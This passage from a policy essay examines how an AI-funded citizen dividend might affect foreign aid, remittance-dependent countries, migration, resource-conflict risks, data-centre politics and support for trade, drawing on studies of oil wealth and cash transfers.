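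Donor governments gave $174.3 billion in aid in 2025 (OECD, 2026), half of what the example fund would pay out. That would be about $215 for each person in extreme poverty, but much aid goes to other people and purposes, such as hosting refugees in donor countries. Aid fell 23.1% after inflation that year, the largest yearly drop on record. According to a later OECD brief, Germany, France, Japan, Britain and the United States accounted for 93% of the decline.

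American aid was $29.0 billion, or about $85 per resident. Sending the whole example fund abroad would mean giving 12 times as much, just after the country made deep cuts, so Congress is very unlikely to agree. A smaller share is easier to imagine:

| Share of the payout sent abroad | Payment to each US resident | Payment to each person in extreme poverty |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,030 | $0 |
| 1% | $1,020 | $4 |
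| 10% | $925 | $43 |
| 50% | $515 | $216 |
| All | $0 | $432 |

A 10% share would be $35 billion, more than the United States gave in aid in 2025, and would cost an American household of four about $410 a year. A 1% share would cost the same household about $41. Split among everyone in extreme poverty, it would be too little to matter much, but it could pay about 8 million people $430 a year. This is a good argument for starting with a few of the poorest places, as Yelizarova proposes, though roughly 800 million equally poor people would have to wait.

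## Effects on political stability

Congress would probably keep nearly all of an AI dividend at home, and so would most other governments with AI companies to tax. One objection is that national dividends would make the world less stable, because a few rich countries would protect their own people from AI's effects while people elsewhere lost income, tried to move or fought over what was left. No country has paid an AI dividend yet, so the evidence comes from remittances, cash transfers and oil.

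### Lost remittances

Migrants often send money home to support their families, and these remittances would stop if AI took the migrants' jobs in rich countries. A citizens-only dividend would then help unemployed citizens but not the migrants or their families.

*The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) estimates how far this risk extends, starting with a score for each of 141 countries' direct exposure to AI. The score is the average exposure of a country's occupations, weighted by employment in each. It ranges from 0.14 in Burundi, where most people farm, to 0.37 in Luxembourg, where many work in finance. A high score means that AI could speed up or take over a lot of today's work, so it can indicate higher productivity as well as lost jobs.

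They then adjust each country's score for the exposure of the countries its remittances come from. Of the 19 countries where remittances exceed 10% of GDP, 18 become more exposed. Tajikistan's direct score is only 0.222, but remittances equalled 47.9% of its GDP in 2024, and an estimated 79% of them come from Russia, which scores 0.298. The adjustment raises Tajikistan's score to 0.300, about the level of a country three-quarters of the way up the direct ranking. El Salvador, Guatemala and Honduras also move up, because remittances are about a quarter of their GDP and more than 80% of that money comes from the United States.

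This measure probably exaggerates the danger to Tajikistan. It assumes migrants do the same mix of jobs as everyone else in the host country, but a Tajik in Moscow is much more likely to work on a building site than in a bank. Migrants also tend to move to richer countries, which score higher, so the adjustment was bound to raise nearly every score. For now, the countries most at risk are those whose emigrants work in offices. That would change if robots became good at construction and care work.

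If AI cut Tajikistan's remittances by 10%, the country would lose $680 million a year, nearly 5% of its GDP. If the example fund paid everyone in the world $43, Tajikistan's roughly 10.6 million people would get about $455 million, or two-thirds of the loss. A Russian dividend based on residence would also help, since Tajik workers in Russia could send some of it home. AI would cause the loss with or without a dividend, so the fair criticism of a national dividend is that it may leave migrants out.

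It's unclear how much unrest a fall in remittances would cause. Remittances to Tajikistan fell by about a third in 2015, after the rouble collapsed. The government survived, although a deputy defence minister led a short armed mutiny that year and the authorities banned the main opposition party. One case can't show how much the lost money contributed to the mutiny or the ban. Remittances that fell while the host country's economy and currency were holding up would be a better warning of AI's effect.

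### Cash that helps people leave

Trials of cash payments suggest that sending some AI wealth to poor countries could increase migration pressure, although governments that worry about migration often hope that money spent there will persuade people to stay.

The Comoros is a poor island country in the Indian Ocean, close to the French island of Mayotte, where income per person is about ten times as high. Comorians have needed a visa to enter Mayotte since 1995, so many cross illegally in small fishing boats, and thousands have died. A place on a boat costs between $230 and $1,150. In the villages where researchers ran a trial, the typical person lived on about $460 a year.

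In *Cash Transfers and Migration*, Gazeaud, Mvukiyehe and Sterck studied a public works scheme in 62 of these villages. Village committees listed the poorest households, and a public lottery picked which could take part. Each winning household could send one adult to do jobs such as planting trees, for $2.30 a day. By the follow-up survey in 2018, winners had received between $140 and $320. Among households that lost the lottery, 7.8% had a member who had moved to Mayotte since the first survey and was still there, compared with 10.8% of winners, an increase of 38%.

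The increase in migration came mostly from households that had little saved or disliked taking risks. This suggests that the money helped people pay for the boat and made them more willing to make a dangerous trip, although these comparisons are exploratory. The work requirement didn't keep people at home, because each household chose who would do the work. Most chose a woman, and the migrants were usually other members of the household.

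Studies elsewhere have found different effects on migration. *How do social protection programmes in the Global South affect migration decisions?* (Himmelstine, Gagnon and Hagen-Zanker, 2023) reviewed 76 of them. Of the 33 that covered international migration, 13 found that the programme increased it, nine found a decrease, six found mixed effects and five found no effect. The closest match to a dividend is probably a pension that people get without having paid in, since it is regular and lasts for years. Seven of the nine studies of such pensions found that more members of the pensioner's household migrated, though mostly within their own country.

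In *Do Cash Transfers Deter Migration?*, Clemens (2022) considers the evidence clearer than this count implies. Randomised trials found that payments increased emigration from Mexico, Honduras, Nicaragua and the Comoros, and the effect in Honduras was still visible eight years after the payments ended. Clemens also argues that the research on Mexico's main programme conflicts less than it seems. One study found that migration to the United States fell in the first year, but the fall was clear only for people joining relatives. These were mostly women, and the programme in effect required a woman to be present to collect the money. Another study found that migration for work rose over the same period.

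Counting studies gives weak ones the same weight as strong ones, so Clemens's reading is probably the better guide. But there is still little good evidence. Adhikari and Gentilini's *Should I stay or should I go* started with 269 papers on the subject and found only 10 relevant empirical studies. A randomised trial by Simon, Schwartz and Hudson, *Can Foreign Aid Reduce the Desire to Emigrate?* (2025), found that aid reduced people's wish to emigrate, but the effect faded after six months.

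Payments are more likely to keep people at home if the person who might leave has to stay to collect them. Clemens concludes that this condition must be strict and last as long as the government wants the effect to last. India's rural employment scheme, which offers up to 100 days of paid work a year to people who turn up for it, reduced migration to richer areas. A poor country's own dividend could meet the same conditions with a residence rule, because each adult would lose a payment by leaving. The Marshall Islands' basic income already works this way, and stops for most people after 90 days abroad.

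The example fund's $430 a year for each person in extreme poverty would pay for the cheapest place on a boat to Mayotte, with $200 left over. A family of six would get about $2,600 a year, which would give them a reason to stay as well as the means to send someone. The Comoros trial can't show which effect would be stronger with sums that large. Emigration can cause political trouble in countries that don't want the newcomers, though it isn't a form of instability in itself, and migrants often support the people who stay behind. To see whether payments were increasing emigration, a government could compare departures from places that receive them with departures from similar places that don't. It would need to do this for at least a year or two, because the effect in the Comoros took time to appear.

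### Oil wealth and civil war

People sometimes fight over the places that produce wealth. A higher oil price gives people more reason to seize an oil field, and rebels who hold one can buy weapons with the proceeds.

Oil's reputation for causing political instability is worse than the evidence fully supports. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross 2018), a review of the research, lists corruption, weaker accountability and civil war among the apparent effects of resource wealth, but finds considerable disagreement about how they come about. *Refineries, Pipelines and Petroleum Fields* (Dreher, Pan and Herrmann 2026) reports that an analysis of 46 natural experiments found no consistent average effect of commodity prices on conflict. Higher oil prices more often increased violence, whereas higher prices for crops that employ many people often reduced it, probably because people with decent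 incomes have more to lose by fighting.

Dreher and colleagues divide low- and middle-income countries into squares about 55 kilometres across and compare squares with and without oil in the same country and month, from 1989 to 2021. When the oil price rose, serious organised violence increased in the squares with oil and fell in nearby squares without it. Armed groups seem to have moved towards the oil, which may explain why studies of whole countries often find no effect. Protests spread to neighbouring squares as well. Violence rose more where domestic owners, especially state-owned companies, controlled the oil, perhaps because local groups had a better chance of capturing the money.

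The location of the oil can reverse the effect. Andersen, Nordvik and Tesei (2022), in *Oil Price Shocks and Conflict Escalation*, studied 132 countries between 1962 and 2009. In a country like Iraq, where most of the oil is on land, a one-standard-deviation rise in the oil price raised the chance of conflict escalating by 3 percentage points, or 28%. In Azerbaijan, where most of the oil is offshore, a similar rise reduced the chance by 1.6 points, or 39%. Rebels can loot a pipeline or hold an oil field on land, but income from an offshore platform goes almost entirely to the central government, which can spend it on its army.

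### Whether AI regions resemble oil regions

AI wealth should be less likely than oil to cause wars because it can move. Whoever controls an oil field can sell the oil, but the value of an AI company lies mostly in its models, staff and customers. Rebels who seized a data centre would hold its chips, but the company could run its models elsewhere. A chip plant is much harder to move, but it would soon stop working without foreign machines, materials and engineers. As with offshore oil, the money goes to shareholders and the central government, and armed groups can't easily divert it. The drawback is that governments can't count on AI companies to stay. These companies can use the threat of leaving against governments, which oil companies mostly can't do because they are tied to their fields.

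Like oil companies, AI's owners need few workers, but AI can also replace workers in other industries. Andersen and colleagues cite research on Colombia in which violence rose when oil prices rose but fell when coffee prices rose, and coffee employs many more people than oil. If AI pushed down wages across a poor country, it would weaken one of the main reasons people stay out of armed groups. This is a more serious worry than fighting over data centres, and a dividend would only partly address it, because people could collect the payment and still fight.

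Resource wealth can also make a region want to leave its country. *No Extraction Without Representation*, which uses geology to predict where oil is, links oil to separatist wars rather than to wars for control of the central government. In rich democracies, oil can win votes for separatist parties instead. Scotland and Wales both had small nationalist parties when companies began to find large amounts of oil off Scotland in the early 1970s. According to VoxEU's *Separatism on the rise*, each giant discovery added about 2 percentage points to the Scottish National Party's vote share, and oil explains about two-thirds of the party's gains that decade. More generally, a 10% rise in a region's wealth relative to the rest of the country goes with about 3 more points for separatist parties, but only where some people already want to leave.

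South Korea's chip region doesn't meet that condition. Most of Samsung's and SK Hynix's main plants are in the belt south of Seoul, and people who live near the centre of power have little reason to secede. The dispute over Taiwan's status is older than the island's chip industry.

A dividend would make transfers out of California easy to calculate. If Californian companies supplied half of the example fund's $350 billion, they would pay in $175 billion, and the state's 39 million people would get back about $40 billion. A separatist party could campaign on that gap, even though the companies' shareholders live all over the world. But California has no sizable separatist party, and the Scottish evidence suggests that money alone wouldn't create one. The danger would be greater in a country that already has a strong regional party, if that party began to campaign on AI revenue.

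Places with data centres look more like places with refineries and pipelines, which Dreher and colleagues associate with protests and attacks on infrastructure more than with organised war. A local government can come to depend on data centres. Planetizen's *Data centers can bring in millions in tax revenue* reports that one county in Virginia gets about 40% of its general fund from them. Residents are more reluctant, and *Most Americans Do Not Want a Data Center in Their Area* (Balu, 2026) discusses how officials could weigh their objections against economic growth. Developers have offered cash, animal shelters and even a lazy river, an artificial stream for floating on (Hoplamazian, *Want an Animal Shelter?*, 2026). Some of these offers become formal contracts, and the Federation of American Scientists' *A Guide to Better Data Center Policy for Local Governments* (2026) analyses eight of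 them to help other communities negotiate. These are ordinary planning disputes, and the comparison with oil regions would be close only if there were sabotage or organised violence.

### Residents who get nothing

A payment that some residents get and their neighbours don't could cause resentment, particularly if AI had put both out of work. Kuwait provides the closest thing to a test of this. In February 2011, a month after the emir announced the cash grant for citizens, more than a thousand stateless Bidoon demonstrated. But they were asking for citizenship and documents, and uprisings were spreading across the Arab world, so the grant was at most one cause.

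The millions of foreign workers in the Gulf have seldom protested about being left out. They came for the wages, most expect to go home, and their host governments can deport them if they make trouble. A democracy can't, or shouldn't, rely on that kind of stability. A permanent resident in Ohio, for example, is free to protest but can't vote on who gets the dividend.

Elections may reduce conflict over public revenue. In *Cohesive Institutions and Political Violence*, Fetzer and Kyburz found that conflict in Nigeria rose with the oil revenue that local governments received, but much less where and when those governments were elected, perhaps because rival groups then had another way to compete for the money. Dreher and colleagues found that the effect of oil prices on violence depended partly on ethnic exclusion.

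Exclusion is probably easier to accept when it ends. Newcomers to Alaska wait up to 33 months and then get the same dividend as everyone else, and the wait has led to lawsuits but not riots. Many stateless Bidoon families, by contrast, have been excluded for generations. Paying more people can also cause resentment. In Macau, residents objected to payments for people who had moved away. Protests for legal status by people who pay taxes but get no dividend would be a more serious sign of instability than complaints about the money.

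### Payments that calm conflict

Dividends might also make countries more peaceful. Cordella and Onder, in *Sharing oil rents and political violence*, model a government that shares oil money with people who might rebel. In the model, large transfers prevent conflict but small ones can trigger it, because sharing leaves less for rebels to win but also gives them more to spend on fighting. Suppose the government collects $100 million a year. If it hands over $5 million, $95 million is left to fight for, and the rebels may be able to afford a war. If it hands over $80 million, only $20 million is left.

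Cordella and Onder conclude that paying people directly prevents conflict better than paying regional governments. A regional government that wants to secede can spend its share on soldiers, whereas rebels would have to collect individual payments household by household. Brookings' *Cash for peace?*, which explains the model, adds that governments shouldn't start small and expand, although that is how they usually introduce a new programme. In one of its examples, sharing revenue helped to end the war in Aceh, Indonesia, in 2005. In another, a 1991 reform in Colombia gave local governments more money and made it easier for guerrillas and paramilitaries to take some of it. Since the money in both cases went to governments, the examples show the risk of paying governments better than they show the benefit of paying individuals.

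In December 2010, Iran's government sharply raised the prices of fuel and bread, which it had long kept low, and began paying nearly every Iranian about $45 a month in compensation. It put the first payments into people's accounts before prices rose, and there was little unrest. By November 2019, inflation and a weaker currency had reduced the payment to about $4. That month the government raised petrol prices overnight and promised new payments that people had not yet received. Protests broke out across the country, and security forces killed hundreds of people. Sanctions had also made Iranians much poorer by then, so the payments can't explain the whole difference in unrest, but people evidently trusted money they had already received more than money they were promised.

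The richest oil states have mostly avoided civil war. Basedau and Lay compared oil producers and found less conflict where oil income per person was very high, and more where a country depended on oil without earning much per person. The rich producers could afford generous public spending and strong security forces, and many had foreign protectors. In 2011 Saudi Arabia promised its people about $130 billion in extra spending and had only limited protests. Bahrain, which has much less oil and a Shia majority under a Sunni royal family, had a mass uprising, and Saudi Arabia sent troops to help end it. A dividend of $1,030 a year is far smaller than what Gulf citizens receive, so it probably wouldn't have a similar effect.

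This kind of peace can leave citizens with less power. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments look after citizens partly because they need their taxes and help in keeping order, and that AI could reduce both needs. Irwin and colleagues compare the result to states that live off oil, and want governments to tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after their people. They go too far in describing most Saudis and Omanis as living in abject poverty. Citizens of both countries are fairly well off on average, but they lack a say in government.

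A dividend's effect on political stability depends on who controls it. Gillies, in a paper for the Center for Global Development, examines a proposal for governments to pay resource revenue to citizens and then tax it as normal income. The government would have to ask citizens for the money back, and citizens would know how much there was. If Congress taxed the example fund's payments at 20%, it would collect $70 billion and have to defend that tax to voters. But a ruler who can stop the payments at will gains power from them. Under Sanders's bill, Congress would set the amount each year, so voters could punish it for a cut but couldn't prevent one.

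### Support for trade and aid

Supporters of a dividend can also argue that people who share in the gains from AI will be less inclined to demand tariffs. This is plausible but seems not to have been tested directly. The nearest evidence is discouraging. Heatmap's *Data Center Developers Can't Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) reports that President Trump's "data center dividend" appears to have backfired, and cites a poll to help explain why. However, people may object more strongly to a large building near their homes than to AI or imports in general, so this is a weak guide to how they would react to a national payment. Pollsters could learn more by asking the same people about tariffs before and after a country's first dividend.

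A fund that owns shares would give voters a more concrete reason to want open markets abroad, since foreign bans on American AI would reduce their payments. But voters would have the same reason to back retaliation, which Trump has already threatened, against countries that tax AI sales, and this could make trade disputes worse.

One argument is that voters who feel secure will begrudge foreign aid less, and that a fixed share of a growing fund is easier to defend than a yearly budget item that competes with hospitals. The record of oil states partly supports this. After the price rises of the 1970s, Saudi Arabia and its neighbours gave a much larger share of their income in aid than Western donors did, but they cut their aid when prices fell in the 1980s. Norway gives about 1% of its national income, one of the highest shares in the world, but pays no dividend, so a country can be generous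 with resource wealth without one.

A dividend might make foreign aid harder to defend. Few Americans could say what aid costs them now, but if Congress sent part of the example fund's payout abroad, every household could see how much smaller its dividend was as a result. Tying aid to AI shares would also pass swings in share prices on to the people least able to cope with them. If the fund's value fell by a quarter, a payment of $43 to someone in extreme poverty would drop to $32. Congress could soften the fall by basing the foreign share on the fund's average value over several years.
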